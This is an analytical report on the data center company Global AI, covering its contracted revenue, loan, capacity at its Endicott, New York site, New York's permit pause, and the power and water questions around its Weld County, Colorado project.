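| Five years | $1.24 billion | 135 megawatts | 180 megawatts |
| Six years | $1.03 billion | 110 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

These are loose estimates. CoreWeave has many older chips, which generate less revenue per unit of electricity than GB300s, and it sells software and storage as well as computing. Its active power may also include cooling, which critical IT load excludes. Even so, fulfilling the contracts probably requires well over 100 megawatts, but Global AI reported an initial 16 megawatts of critical IT load in March.

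For the delivered contracts, the same method gives about $147 million a year from 16 megawatts at CoreWeave's third-quarter rate, so bringing in $1 billion would take almost seven years. The repayment example assumed $200 million a year, which would require about $12.5 million per megawatt. Newer chips and a premium for privacy might explain that price, but it seems at least as likely that Global AI had delivered more than 16 megawatts by August.

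### Who the customers are

Issa told theCUBE that the contracts were "with investment-grade companies" and that "everything's investment grade". He said this almost six months before the loan, so it cannot cover contracts the company signed after the interview. No public source names a customer for any part of the $6.2 billion, though HUMAIN, the Saudi partner, is a possible one.

Companies in this business often keep customers' names secret, even when they are publicly listed. SharonAI, a Nasdaq-listed Australian neocloud, announced a five-year, $1.32 billion contract with an unnamed AI laboratory (Converge Digest, 2026). Global AI has a stronger reason for secrecy than most, since it sells to organizations that worry about exposure. J.P. Morgan has presumably seen the names, but the public cannot check the customers' credit quality.

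An investment-grade rating also applies to a particular legal entity. If a well-rated corporation signs through a subsidiary and does not guarantee the subsidiary's debts, the operator has a claim only on the subsidiary. Ratings can also fall over six years.

A customer's credit can matter more to lenders than the operator's. Moody's gave an A3 rating to CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, which is supported by contracts with Meta. Latham & Watkins called it the first investment-grade financing secured by this kind of hardware and a customer contract. Moody's rated CoreWeave's August loan, which has a wider mix of customers, five steps lower. The two loans differ in other ways, but the gap suggests how much a customer like Meta might matter to a lender.

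Global AI probably has few customers. Issa told theCUBE that some insist on having a data center to themselves. He also said "from experience" that some customers with machines at two locations do not want them connected. The company had only one data center running, so at least one customer may already have signed up for a second site. If Global AI had ten customers with equal contracts, each would account for $620 million, more than the entire loan. A customer that large could demand a lower price halfway through its contract, and Global AI might find it cheaper to agree than to sue.

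### The case for lending against the contracts

The lenders' case rests on four premises:

1. The contracts oblige the customers to pay.
2. The customers have the money.
3. The capacity arrives on time.
4. The income lasts longer than the debt.

A take-or-pay clause largely establishes the first. Still, a customer that regrets its contract can look for a breach, such as too many hours of downtime, and use it to bargain. Lenders try to prevent this by reading the contracts before they lend and requiring the borrower to get their consent for major changes. They may also require a large fee if the customer leaves early. Whether Global AI's contracts contain such a fee is unknown.

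The second premise is the easiest to accept if Issa is right about the ratings, because investment-grade companies seldom default. But the ratings don't measure how useful customers find the service. A profitable customer that has lost interest in AI might hire lawyers to get out of the contract, while a weaker company that depends on the machines might pay on time every month.

Timing is the biggest uncertainty for the undelivered $5.2 billion. Global AI has completed one data center, and Weld County has cited it for working without permits at the next. But customers had few alternatives in 2026. Issa's claim that he could sell 500 megawatts "within a couple of days" is a sales pitch, but CoreWeave's price increases also suggest strong demand. A customer facing a six-month delay might well wait, as CoreWeave's did, because a new supplier could take longer. If the lenders are releasing the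 loan in stages, their losses from a delay are limited, but Global AI has to fund any overrun.

The fourth premise fails if the loan outlasts the contracts and the aging chips then earn too little. CoreWeave's management said that GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation and its 2020 Ampere generation were renting for 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter. That is good evidence against the view that AI chips lose their earning power within three years. However, Global Data Center Hub points out that the figures come from remarks on a call, not from a published price index, and that scarcity pricing ends when supply catches up.

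The lenders' case is fairly strong if the loan depends only on machines already running in Endicott, because they can then largely ignore construction delays. If the loan depends on the next data center, their case depends on a young company's ability to build it.

### Nscale's $103 billion and CoreWeave's $132.5 billion

A company's contract total can be a poor measure of its present size. In early August 2026, Nscale was preparing to go public on the strength of $51 billion in contracts, though its 2025 revenue was about $33 million, according to *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026). Four weeks later, it was telling investors that the total was $103 billion.

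Most of the increase came from one deal. *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nscale's contract with Anthropic is worth $45 billion and that Microsoft and Google both turned it down. Anthropic accounts for about 44 percent of the total. Microsoft and Google may have disliked the price or the risk, or lacked the capacity.

Nscale's contracts last 5.7 years on average, which implies revenue of about $18 billion a year. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* describes these figures as illustrative. Nscale's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026). Annualized revenue would have to grow about 64-fold to reach $18 billion.

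All of this is consistent with the contracts being real. A long contract for a large data center adds a large amount to contracted revenue as soon as both sides sign it, but the company starts earning that revenue only after construction. The contracted total can therefore double before any new machines come into service, and it could fall as quickly if a large customer canceled.

Dividing a company's contracted revenue by its annual revenue gives a crude measure of how much it still has to build. Cape Fear Advisors puts the ratio at 3,133 for Nscale, using its 2025 revenue, and at 9.9 for Oracle, an established software and cloud company. For CoreWeave, the ratio is about 9, using annualized third-quarter revenue. Global AI does not publish its revenue, but if its $1 billion of delivered contracts last three to six years, its ratio is roughly 19 to 37. By this measure, Global AI has more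 left to build relative to its revenue than CoreWeave, but far less than Nscale.

CoreWeave reports its backlog every quarter, so outsiders can track it. The total rose from about $104 billion at the end of June 2026 to $132.5 billion at the end of September. In that quarter, CoreWeave contracted for more than 900 megawatts of new power and brought about 200 megawatts online. It had contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts in all, of which about 1.7 were running. It raised its revenue forecast for the year but left its forecast for active power unchanged.

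A few large buyers account for much of CoreWeave's backlog. The Meta contracts behind the $8.5 billion loan are worth $19 billion or more, about a seventh of the backlog. OpenAI is another big customer, and CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent on the day of the report about OpenAI's lower annualized revenue. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the record shows only that the fall followed the report. It also notes that the numerical thresholds for what a company must disclose about a customer apply to a single year or transaction. A customer that has promised billions from 2028 onward may therefore not appear as a large one in this year's accounts.

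CoreWeave's debts are hard to carry despite its huge backlog. Its interest bill for the third quarter was $846 million, more than double its adjusted operating income of $379 million. The company has ruled out new unsecured debt for now, and one analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. In its defense, CoreWeave is borrowing for data centers that have yet to earn anything, and its profits are rising. Global AI's lenders would want to know whether the machines already running can earn enough to cover the interest until the next ones start up.

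### Nvidia as supplier, investor and partner

Nvidia makes Global AI's chips, has invested in the company, lists it among its cloud partners and helps it with the engineering. Issa told theCUBE that his company could not get the machines working without the "brain trust" at Nvidia and help from Supermicro, which builds the servers. An Nvidia director praised Global AI's "focus on delivering performant, sovereign AI at scale" in the company's March release.

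Nvidia has helped create the demand that Global AI hopes to meet. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea of AI sovereignty. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own AI.

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier funds a customer that then buys its products. Suppose Nvidia invests $30 million in a data center company, which borrows another $70 million and spends the full $100 million on Nvidia's machines. Nvidia has paid out $30 million, received up to $100 million in sales and still owns shares in its customer. The machines are real and may earn a good return, but Nvidia supplied $30 million of the money spent on them, so the full $100 million isn't evidence of independent demand.

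Nvidia does this on a large scale. It holds about $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, Stanciuc reported in September 2026, and had promised $1 billion to Nscale. According to Gillespie (2026), Huang said he approached only six investment firms for the $500 billion financing plan and none turned him down.

With CoreWeave, Nvidia went further and became a buyer of last resort. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3 billion take-or-pay agreement that requires Nvidia to pay, until April 2032, for capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to others. No public information suggests that Global AI has a similar arrangement. But since its customers are unknown, outsiders cannot rule out that some of the $6.2 billion comes from Nvidia or companies it has funded.

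There are good reasons not to worry too much about Nvidia funding its customers. Suppliers in many industries help their customers pay, and Nvidia knows better than most investors which operators can run its machines. Rising rents for old GPUs suggest that people are using the chips, which would be odd if demand depended on Nvidia's money. A promise like the one to CoreWeave also reduces a lender's risk, as long as Nvidia can afford to keep it.

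The stronger worry is that a lender's protections could fail together, because the customer contracts, the hardware and Nvidia's support all depend on the same market. If demand for AI computing fell, Global AI's customers might want to leave just as its chips lost value, and Nvidia would have less money and less reason to rescue the company.

How much this matters for Global AI depends mainly on where its customers get their money. A drug company that pays for computing out of its drug sales brings in money from outside the AI industry. An AI startup that pays with money raised from Nvidia, or from investors excited about AI, could run short of cash at the same time as Global AI. A binding contract with either would count toward the $6.2 billion in the same way.

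## How much computing capacity Global AI has and plans

Global AI must build the data centers its customers have signed up for to earn the undelivered $5.2 billion. In March 2026 it reported 16 megawatts of capacity at Endicott and a plan to reach a gigawatt, more than 60 times as much, by the end of 2029. Several other capacity figures have been reported, but they do not all measure the same thing.

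### From land to working chips

A data center company can truthfully announce large figures years before it has any computers running, usually starting with acreage. Global AI owns 438 acres in Colorado, but a site also needs electricity to run AI models.

The next category is power that a developer has requested from a utility or grid operator. In New York, data center requests totaled nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts filed in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A request does not commit a developer to build. Developers often apply in several places and then choose one, so much of that 12 gigawatts will probably never be built.

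If the utility accepts a request, it promises an amount of power by a given date, often on condition that the developer pays for new lines or a substation. Connected power is the amount that the wires, transformers and generators at a site can deliver today. The critical IT load is the part of that power left for the computers after cooling and other overhead. If overhead adds 25% to the computers' power use, 16 megawatts of computers need a 20-megawatt supply.

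Even the critical IT load sets only an upper limit on the number of chips in use, and the actual number can be much lower. A hall with 16 megawatts available for computers may be half empty, and its racks may be waiting for tests or for the customer to accept them. Lenders care most about the chips a customer has accepted and must pay for.

### Sorting the published figures

Global AI's March release described the 16 megawatts as "initial critical IT load," which makes that figure the clearest. Data Center Map lists Endicott at 32 megawatts without specifying what that measures. It also describes the site as two buildings, so the figure could be 16 megawatts for each, the site's total supply, or planned capacity. Such directories often rely on what operators tell them, so the 32-megawatt figure is weaker evidence than the 16.

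The targets of 100 megawatts in 2026, 250 in 2027 and a gigawatt in 2029 are probably for critical IT load across all of Global AI's sites, not just Endicott. Most of the release is about Endicott and its "continued capacity expansion", but it is "the company" that "ramps up to 100 MW throughout 2026", and the closing description of the business mentions deployments across the United States and "1 gigawatt of critical capacity". The targets also seem to be running totals, since ramping "up to" 100 megawatts fits poorly with yearly additions.

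Global AI corrected its December 2025 release about HUMAIN, but no corrected version of its March release is known. The March release contains at least one typing error ("brining 100MW on line"), but 100 megawatts is presumably the figure the company meant to announce.

| Figure | Published by | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| 16 MW | Global AI, March 2026 | Critical IT load at Endicott |
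| 32 MW | Data Center Map | Unclear: total supply, IT load or a plan for Endicott |
| 100 MW in 2026 | Global AI, March 2026 | Target for IT load at all sites |
| 250 MW in 2027 | Global AI, March 2026 | Target for IT load at all sites |
| 1 GW in 2029 | Global AI, March 2026 | Target for IT load at all sites |

None of these figures shows how much power a utility has promised or connected. That is a serious gap for a lender, because when a data center opens often depends on when a utility can deliver power.

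### Seven thousand chips or seven thousand racks

According to the March release, Global AI was also "actively deploying 7000 GB300s". The term "GB300" can mean a single chip or, as shorthand for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Issa uses it to mean a rack. He told SiliconANGLE that "Each GB300 is an exaflop" (a billion billion calculations per second) and shortly afterward that "each rack is an exaflop". If the release follows his usage, the company was installing about half a million chips.

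The arithmetic rules that out. The power figures below assume 140 kilowatts per rack, slightly below Issa's minimum of 150. The debt figures use the ratio from Mistral AI's loan.

| | If the 7,000 are chips | If the 7,000 are racks |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | About 97 | 7,000 |
| Chips | 7,000 | 504,000 |
| Power for the racks | About 14 MW | 980 MW |
| Debt at $60,000 a chip | $420 million | $30 billion |

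Endicott's 16 megawatts would be enough for 7,000 chips but not 7,000 racks. The chips would leave about 2 megawatts for storage, network equipment and the older GB200 systems there. Seven thousand racks would use nearly all the power the company hopes to have in 2029. The conclusion is the same at 150 kilowatts per rack, when the chips would need about 15 megawatts and the racks 1,050.

Microsoft used the same loose wording when it announced a cluster of "more than 4,600 NVIDIA GB300 NVL72", which taken literally would be more than 4,600 racks. Nvidia's account, Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, gives the figure as over 4,600 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft deploys world's first 'supercomputer-scale' GB300 NVL72 Azure cluster* gives the exact number as 4,608, which is 64 full racks. Global AI's 7,000 must be rounded, since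 97 racks hold 6,984 chips and 98 hold 7,056.

The speed of Microsoft's cluster supports Issa's claim of an exaflop per rack. Tom's Hardware puts it at 92.1 exaflops, or 1.44 per rack. That figure is for inference with very low-precision numbers, and the same machines are slower at work that needs more precision. On the same measure, Global AI's 97 racks would reach about 140 exaflops, about 50% more than Microsoft's cluster. Microsoft's was the first large cluster of its kind, but the company described it as the first of many.

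It is less certain that all 7,000 chips were in Endicott in March. The release describes the Endicott installation as complete but the 7,000 chips as still being deployed. The writer may have been careless about tense, or some of the chips may have been due to go elsewhere or arrive later. The 14 megawatts of racks are close to the 16 megawatts of IT load, which favors the first explanation.

### What a megawatt costs

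Industry executives told Reuters that computing capacity costs about $50 billion a gigawatt, or $50 million a megawatt. At that price, a 140-kilowatt rack costs $7 million, including its share of the building and the power equipment. The $441 million loan alone would buy about 63 racks, or 9 megawatts. If the loan covered 70 percent of the cost and the owners paid the rest, the total would buy about 90 racks, or 12.6 megawatts, which is not far from the 100 racks that Mistral AI's loan suggests. The loan would therefore probably finance another site close to Endicott in size.

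The building accounts for a small part of the executives' figure. Fortune (2024) reported a price of $250 million for another New York data center, in Orangeburg, with up to 45 megawatts. That is about $5.6 million a megawatt, a ninth of the executives' figure, and presumably excludes the computers. At that price, $441 million would pay for buildings with almost 80 megawatts of capacity. But Global AI offers to buy the computers for its customers, so it has to pay for those too. The Orangeburg price is also two years old and may not include the liquid cooling that Global AI needs.

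The roadmap would cost far more than the company is known to have raised:

| Step | Capacity added | Cost at $50 million a megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 MW to 100 MW, by the end of 2026 | 84 MW | $4.2 billion |
| From 100 MW to 250 MW, in 2027 | 150 MW | $7.5 billion |
| From 250 MW to 1 GW, by the end of 2029 | 750 MW | $37.5 billion |

Global AI's loan would pay for about a tenth of the first step. Mistral AI's loan provides a second way to estimate the cost of the full gigawatt, and the result is similar. A gigawatt would power about 7,100 racks with 514,000 chips. At Mistral's $60,000 of debt per chip, that would require $31 billion in debt. If debt covers 70 percent of the cost, the total is about $44 billion. Both estimates could be off by many billions of dollars, because chip prices will change by 2029 and it is unclear whether the executives were counting total power or only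 the power used by the computers.

At CoreWeave's third-quarter rate of about $9.2 million a year per megawatt, a megawatt of capacity that costs $50 million to build would take almost five and a half years to earn that back, before electricity, staff or interest. Only Global AI's six-year contracts last that long. On shorter contracts, the company would need to charge more than CoreWeave's average, build for less than $50 million a megawatt, or find tenants for old machines. Global AI's newer chips make a higher price plausible.

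Hiring, as well as money, may limit Global AI's growth. Issa told SiliconANGLE that an investor had estimated that only 300 people in the world could build GB300 systems at scale. The number is secondhand and suspiciously round, but if it is even roughly right, a company planning to grow sixfold in a year would have trouble finding enough qualified people.

### The Endicott site

Global AI's data center is at 1701 North Street in Endicott, a village near Binghamton in upstate New York known as the birthplace of IBM. According to Data Center Map, IBM gave up its last premises in the village in October 2023, when it chose not to renew its lease at that address.

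The site is part of the Huron Campus, the former IBM complex owned by Phoenix Investors of Milwaukee, so Global AI is presumably a tenant. If so, it has no building in Endicott to offer its lenders, and any collateral there would be mainly the machines and customer contracts.

Issa said in February that both GB200 and GB300 systems were running. Both need liquid cooling because fans cannot easily remove the heat from a single rack. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a 140-kilowatt rack gives off about as much as 90 household space heaters. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant circulates through metal plates pressed against the chips and carries the heat to a heat exchanger. Global AI wrote in its December 2025 release that only five percent of the world's data centers had such advanced cooling.

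The company plans to buy Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 next, the successor to the GB300 rack. Issa expects racks to use a megawatt each eventually. Sixteen such racks would use all the IT load reported for Endicott in March, so the site could become much more powerful without filling more floor space.

The campus already needs more electricity, according to Chris Pelto, who runs it for Phoenix. In February 2026, work began on a power plant in a parking lot beside a substation of NYSEG, the local utility. WNBF (2026), a local radio station, reported then that the plant would produce eight megawatts and cover an area about 150 feet square. By March the planned output was 9.36 megawatts. The developer is Bloom Energy, a California company that makes fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. A Bloom representative told WNBF that the plant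 would supply Global AI's data center.

If overhead adds a quarter to the computing load, Endicott would draw 20 megawatts. The fuel cells would cover less than half of that even at full output, and the rest has to come from the grid. The amount of power NYSEG has agreed to supply is not public, but it would be a better guide to how far the site can grow than any figure Global AI has released.

Construction crews have since finished the plant. During installation, people on the village's North Side and in nearby Endwell put up with a constant loud mechanical noise for days, WNBF reported. The noise could affect plans for any expansion, which will probably need the village's approval.

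The Whale 99.1 FM's *Equipment Arrives for New Tech Project at Old IBM-Endicott Site* (2026) reported on 1 December that dozens of trucks had delivered equipment to a part of the campus where several IBM buildings once stood. The equipment was in a fenced area with a security guard nearby. The deliveries probably took several days, so some likely arrived in late November.

No one has confirmed whose equipment it is. The president of Phoenix Investors did not return the reporter's call, and the reporter could not reach the campus's local representatives. Global AI is the obvious candidate because it has a data center on the campus and has announced an expansion. But the campus's owner could have found another tenant, and "equipment" might mean electrical gear, cooling units or parts of a building.

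### New York's pause on large data centers

Expanding in Endicott became harder on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, making New York the first state to pause permits for large data centers. Hochul presented the order as a response to AI's demand for power and water and the threat of higher electricity bills (Riley, 2026, *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium*).

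The order tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for certain permits, but it does not ban construction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that a project needing only local approvals, such as zoning and building permits, may be able to go ahead whatever its size. The pause would apply to an expansion at Endicott only if it met several conditions.

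Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the order covers only facilities that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts or more, counting everything on the same site or adjoining sites together. Global AI could not avoid it by putting up two 30-megawatt buildings side by side. Fuel cells would not help either, because the threshold is based on how much power a facility uses, regardless of the source.

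Endicott is below the order's 50-megawatt threshold today. Its 16 megawatts of computers would draw about 20 megawatts including overhead, and even if the 32 megawatts in the directory are IT load, the total would be about 40. Assuming the same overhead, the site would reach the threshold when its computers use 40 megawatts, so Global AI could add about 24 megawatts of computers, or 170 racks, before then. Putting the whole 100-megawatt target in Endicott would take the site far above the threshold.

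If the unidentified equipment belongs to another data center operator on the same campus, the state might count both operators' facilities together, because Davis Polk's summary of the definition refers to a group of facilities and does not mention common ownership. Whether the state would read the definition that way is untested.

The expansion must also need a discretionary state permit, which officials can refuse or attach conditions to. Examples include certain air, water and wetlands permits. Routine registrations and coverage under existing general permits for water discharges can continue. Much would therefore depend on the design, since a large bank of emergency diesel generators could require an air permit that a smaller one would not.

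The pause does not apply to applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July. No public record shows whether Global AI had an application pending. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, note that the order does not address renewing permits for projects already under construction. They add that the department can now require applicants to declare whether a project is connected to a data center, so omitting the words "data center" from an application will not exempt it from the pause.

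The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A commercial data center seems unlikely to qualify, though Global AI might argue that a building is for research if its only customer there is a drug company.

So the order probably doesn't cover a modest expansion at Endicott, but it does cover one that brings the site to 50 megawatts if the expansion needs a discretionary permit that was not well advanced by July.

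The length of the pause is also uncertain, because it ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes a study of the environmental effects of data centers. Kosek and Lee write that the study is due within 12 months, but also call that a target. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no deadline for the study in the order, so a developer can't count on getting a permit in July 2027.

A stricter bill could affect Global AI more than the order does. On 4 June 2026, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Endicott may already be at about that level. The effect there would depend largely on whether a new building on the campus counted as a new data center or as part of the existing one. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center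 Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was still on its way to the governor's desk on 2 December. Hochul's office had earlier said the bill was complex and needed more work, so she may well ask for changes before signing it.

### December 2026

Global AI plans to have 100 megawatts running by the end of 2026. In early December, the only operating capacity it had published was the 16 megawatts from March, and The Whale 99.1 FM still quoted the March announcement when it reported the new deliveries. The remaining 84 megawatts would require about 600 racks, more than six times as many as 7,000 chips fill.

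Global AI may have added machines without announcing them, as its $1 billion of delivered contracts suggests. If all 32 megawatts listed in the directory were IT load in use, the company would be about a third of the way to its target. The Colorado site is still being converted and adds no capacity yet.

The equipment in Endicott almost certainly came too late to count toward 2026, even if it is Global AI's. The company received its first GB300 racks by early December 2025 and finished installing them in mid-March. That took more than three months in existing buildings, whereas the new equipment is on cleared ground.

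Missing the 2026 target alone would not be disastrous, since customers short of computing power have reason to wait, but the later targets are based on Global AI meeting it. If the company enters 2027 with 16 megawatts, it will have to add 234 in a year, nearly 15 times what it reported in Endicott, to reach 250.

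## The Colorado data center and its land, power, water and permits

Global AI's project in Weld County, Colorado, is the best-documented part of its expansion because the county had to debate it in public. By early December 2026, the company owned several hundred acres there and held the main county permit. But the project's long-term water supply depended on the site joining a city, opponents doubted that enough electricity could reach it, and county voters might still overturn the permit.

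A developer needs several approvals and connections before a planned data center becomes capacity, and each one covers less than its name may suggest.

| Step | What it gives the developer | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use permit | The right to use a piece of land for a stated purpose, usually with conditions | Permission for the construction work, or any power or water |
| Building permit | Permission for specific construction work, which inspectors then check | The right to run a data center in the finished building |
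| Will-serve letter | A utility's written statement that it is willing to supply the site | A price, a delivery date or the lines to carry the power |
| Interconnection | A working connection to the grid, sized for an agreed load | Power for a later expansion |
| Annexation | A place inside a city's boundaries, usually with access to its water and other services | The city's approval of whatever the owner wants to build next |

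### The former Kodak plant

The site lies between Windsor and Greeley and was once part of Eastman Kodak's operations in northern Colorado. Its last industrial occupant, Carestream Health, closed the plant in 2024 and laid off 210 workers. In late 2025 a company controlled by the Windsor developer Martin Lind sold the 438-acre site to Global AI for $15.6 million, KUNC reported.

That is about $36,000 an acre, including the buildings. Lind wanted a quick sale because "the risk and cost to hold that thing were enormous". He also said the deal was complex and involved other buildings, so the published price may not reflect the full terms.

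Lind argued that the site suited a data center because it already had enough power for "a couple million square feet for Kodak". Rich Werner, head of Upstate Colorado Economic Development, was more cautious, saying such projects need appropriate infrastructure. Old power lines are an advantage only if they can carry the new load and the new owner has the right to use them. Both points later came up at the county's hearing.

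The company initially planned 18 to 24 megawatts for the first phase, 50 to 60 after an expansion, and perhaps a gigawatt in the long term, according to Naked Denver's *Weld County extends timeline on data center rules*. By September 2026 the first phase had grown to 27.5 megawatts.

It is unclear how much of Global AI's planned gigawatt would be built in Colorado. The Energy Mag's *Global AI Wins Colorado Data Center Permit Amid Power, Water Disputes* cites a company representative who said in February that the Weld County project could expand to one gigawatt. But *Weld County commissioners approve permit for Global AI data center* (Wilson, 2026) notes that the company's website gives one gigawatt as the 2029 goal for its whole network. Both figures may refer to the same capacity, which would put nearly all of the company's planned capacity in Weld County.

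### New rules and unpermitted work

Weld County had no specific rules for data centers when Global AI bought the land. The county commissioners adopted some in April 2026 by a vote of 4 to 1, after about three hours of public comment. According to Weld County (2026), a developer must provide a will-serve letter for electricity and proof of a water supply, and must keep noise within set limits at the property line. The rules ban data centers from agricultural land. In the light industrial zone (I-1), a developer needs a Use by Special Review permit, which the commissioners decide on after a public hearing. In the other two industrial zones, a developer needs only a Site Plan Review, which is an administrative process.

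The final wording made approval harder for Global AI, whose site is in the I-1 industrial zone. An earlier draft that Weld County described would have required only the administrative process in industrial zones, so the company could have avoided a vote by the commissioners.

Scott James cast the only vote against the rules, although he had called data centers "critical infrastructure" (KUNC, *Weld County is embracing the AI data center boom*, 2026). Neighboring Larimer County instead temporarily banned construction of large data centers. Competing bills on data centers failed in the state legislature, which left the matter to local governments. State Senator Cathy Kipp, who sponsored one of the bills, told Arzubi that she had wanted all data centers to disclose their water and electricity use and cover their own costs (*Proposed Northern Colorado data center faces uncertain future following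 gaps in construction*, 2026).

Weld County's new rules apply to any developer, and the county said they were "not about any specific project". But it did take an interest in Global AI's project. CBS News described the county as partnering with the company, and the county's planning director, David Eisenbraun, hoped that more data centers would follow.

Global AI had begun work on the buildings. On 3 August, BizWest reported that county inspectors had found several building-code violations and would return to check whether the company had corrected them. The Greeley Tribune, as cited by The Energy Mag, counted four kinds of work that went beyond the company's existing permits for building repairs. The county also issued numerous stop-work orders, according to Arzubi, who cites Colorado Public Radio.

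The company announced its $441 million loan a week after the report of the violations. It had planned to appeal the citations but had dropped the appeal by 20 August, according to *GlobalAI drops Weld appeal, will work to cure violations* (Heltzell, 2026). It agreed to correct the work and stop building until it had the right permits.

David Foster, the company's attorney, later argued that the county had changed its rules after Global AI had applied for permits and received some of them. He said the company had shown good faith by amending its application and going through the new review. The rule change explains why Global AI needed a new land-use permit halfway through the project. It is a weaker defense against the four violations, because a permit for repairs covers only repairs, whatever the zoning rules are.

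### The hearing of 9 September

The commissioners approved the land-use permit 5 to 0 after a daylong hearing. The planning commission, which advises them, had found on 1 September that the project met the county's criteria. Weld County's *Notice of Hearing* (2026) had listed the commissioners' hearing for 23 September, and it is unclear why they voted two weeks earlier.

The permit covers 41 acres, less than a tenth of the property. The county's definition of a data center also includes backup power only up to 50 megawatts. A gigawatt site with generators for all its computers would need about 20 times that, so Global AI would almost certainly have to return for more approvals.

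More than 400 people and groups had sent written comments, and most speakers at the hearing opposed the project. Patricia Garcia-Nelson, a local environmental activist, complained that a two-year-old company with no record in Colorado had barely tried to consult its neighbors. Asked whether the company had reached out to the community, its representative replied, "No, maybe that's a fault," according to Denver7. After the vote, the company promised to share updates with residents.

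The commissioners partly addressed the worry about the company's record with a bond, which is money the county can claim if Global AI leaves without paying to decommission the data center. They had not settled the wording by the end of the hearing. They discussed requiring the company to restore the building to its current condition but leave in place any improvements a later tenant could use.

The best-funded opponent was probably the Broe Group, a Denver company that develops the neighboring Great Western Industrial Park. Marc Savela of its real estate arm told the commissioners that 600 acres just west of the site were zoned for 2,000 homes. "People do not want to live next to data centers," he said. The board replied that the plant was already industrial and that a data center was a proper way to reuse it. An empty film plant is easier to live beside than a working data center, but anyone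 planning homes next to industrial land had to expect that some industry might return.

James, who chaired the board, argued that the project would revive a vacant building and that companies developing aerospace and military technology needed AI. The second argument would support a data center almost anywhere, so it doesn't answer objections to this location. Another commissioner, Lynette Peppler, said she had shared the concerns about water, electricity and noise until she visited data centers and researched the subject.

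Michael Cadigan, Global AI's chief operating officer, told the commissioners that the first hall could be running by the end of 2026. No report has confirmed that it is running. The company needed more than three months to install its racks in Endicott, and in Colorado it first had to correct the unpermitted work.

### Whether the power can reach the site

Poudre Valley Rural Electric Association, the local electricity cooperative, gave Global AI a will-serve letter for 35 megawatts. That covers the planned first phase of 27.5 megawatts, whether the 27.5 is the critical IT load or the total for the site. If it is the IT load, and cooling and other overhead add a quarter, the site needs about 34 megawatts. If it is the total, about 22 megawatts are left for computers, in line with the earlier plan for 18 to 24. A gigawatt is almost 29 times what the letter covers.

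Hugh Gottschalk, an attorney for Windsor Renewal, which opposed the permit, said the letter did not allocate the power the project needed, committed the cooperative for only three years and did not describe how the electricity would reach the site. Some of Global AI's customers sign contracts for up to six years. If Gottschalk is right about the three-year limit, the company would have to renew its power supply while it still owed those customers service.

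Neighboring businesses also told the commissioners that disputes involving the cooperative, and arrangements between property owners, could affect power delivery. That would undercut Lind's argument about the plant's existing power, because lines that cross or serve several properties are of little use to an owner who lacks the right to draw on them. The published accounts of the hearing do not explain the arrangements in detail.

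Commissioners Kevin Ross and Jason Maxey asked how Global AI could meet the county's requirements without secure access to electricity. Foster answered that the rules required a will-serve letter and that the company had one. This was enough for the permit, and both commissioners voted in favor. But it didn't settle whether the site would have power, which requires an interconnection, and no public document shows that Global AI has one for the new load.

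Residents also feared that the data center would strain the grid and raise their electricity bills. Whether their bills rise depends mostly on who pays for new lines and substations. Kipp's legislation was meant to make data centers pay their own costs, but it failed, so who pays now depends on the terms the cooperative agrees with the company, and those terms are not public.

### Water, Greeley and Windsor

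The permit requires closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water past the machines. The Energy Mag, citing the Greeley Tribune, reports that the system needs 650,000 gallons to fill and 6,500 gallons a year to top up. Wilson puts the first fill at 65,000 gallons, so one of the two figures probably has a misplaced zero. Even the larger amount would fill only about one Olympic swimming pool, and an average American household would use the yearly top-up in about three weeks.

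These figures remove much of the reason to worry about water, at least for the first phase. They exclude other uses, such as drinking water and toilets, and would rise if the company expanded toward a gigawatt. A closed loop also still has to release its heat. Equipment that does this without evaporating water generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling and needs large, noisy fans.

Choosing a water supplier is the harder problem. Greeley and Windsor each wrote a letter offering to supply the water if the property joined that city. The city it joined would gain influence over a large industrial site and, if Lind is right that data centers "pay enormous property taxes", a good deal of revenue.

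Windsor surrounds the property except for a strip about 20 feet wide near the southern end. Kodak insisted on the strip when it sold the surrounding land to a Broe company. A Colorado city can annex land it completely surrounds without the owner's consent, so the strip lets Global AI choose between Windsor and Greeley or stay outside both. Greeley could use the strip for a "flagpole" annexation, in which a city annexes a narrow piece of land to reach a larger one beyond it.

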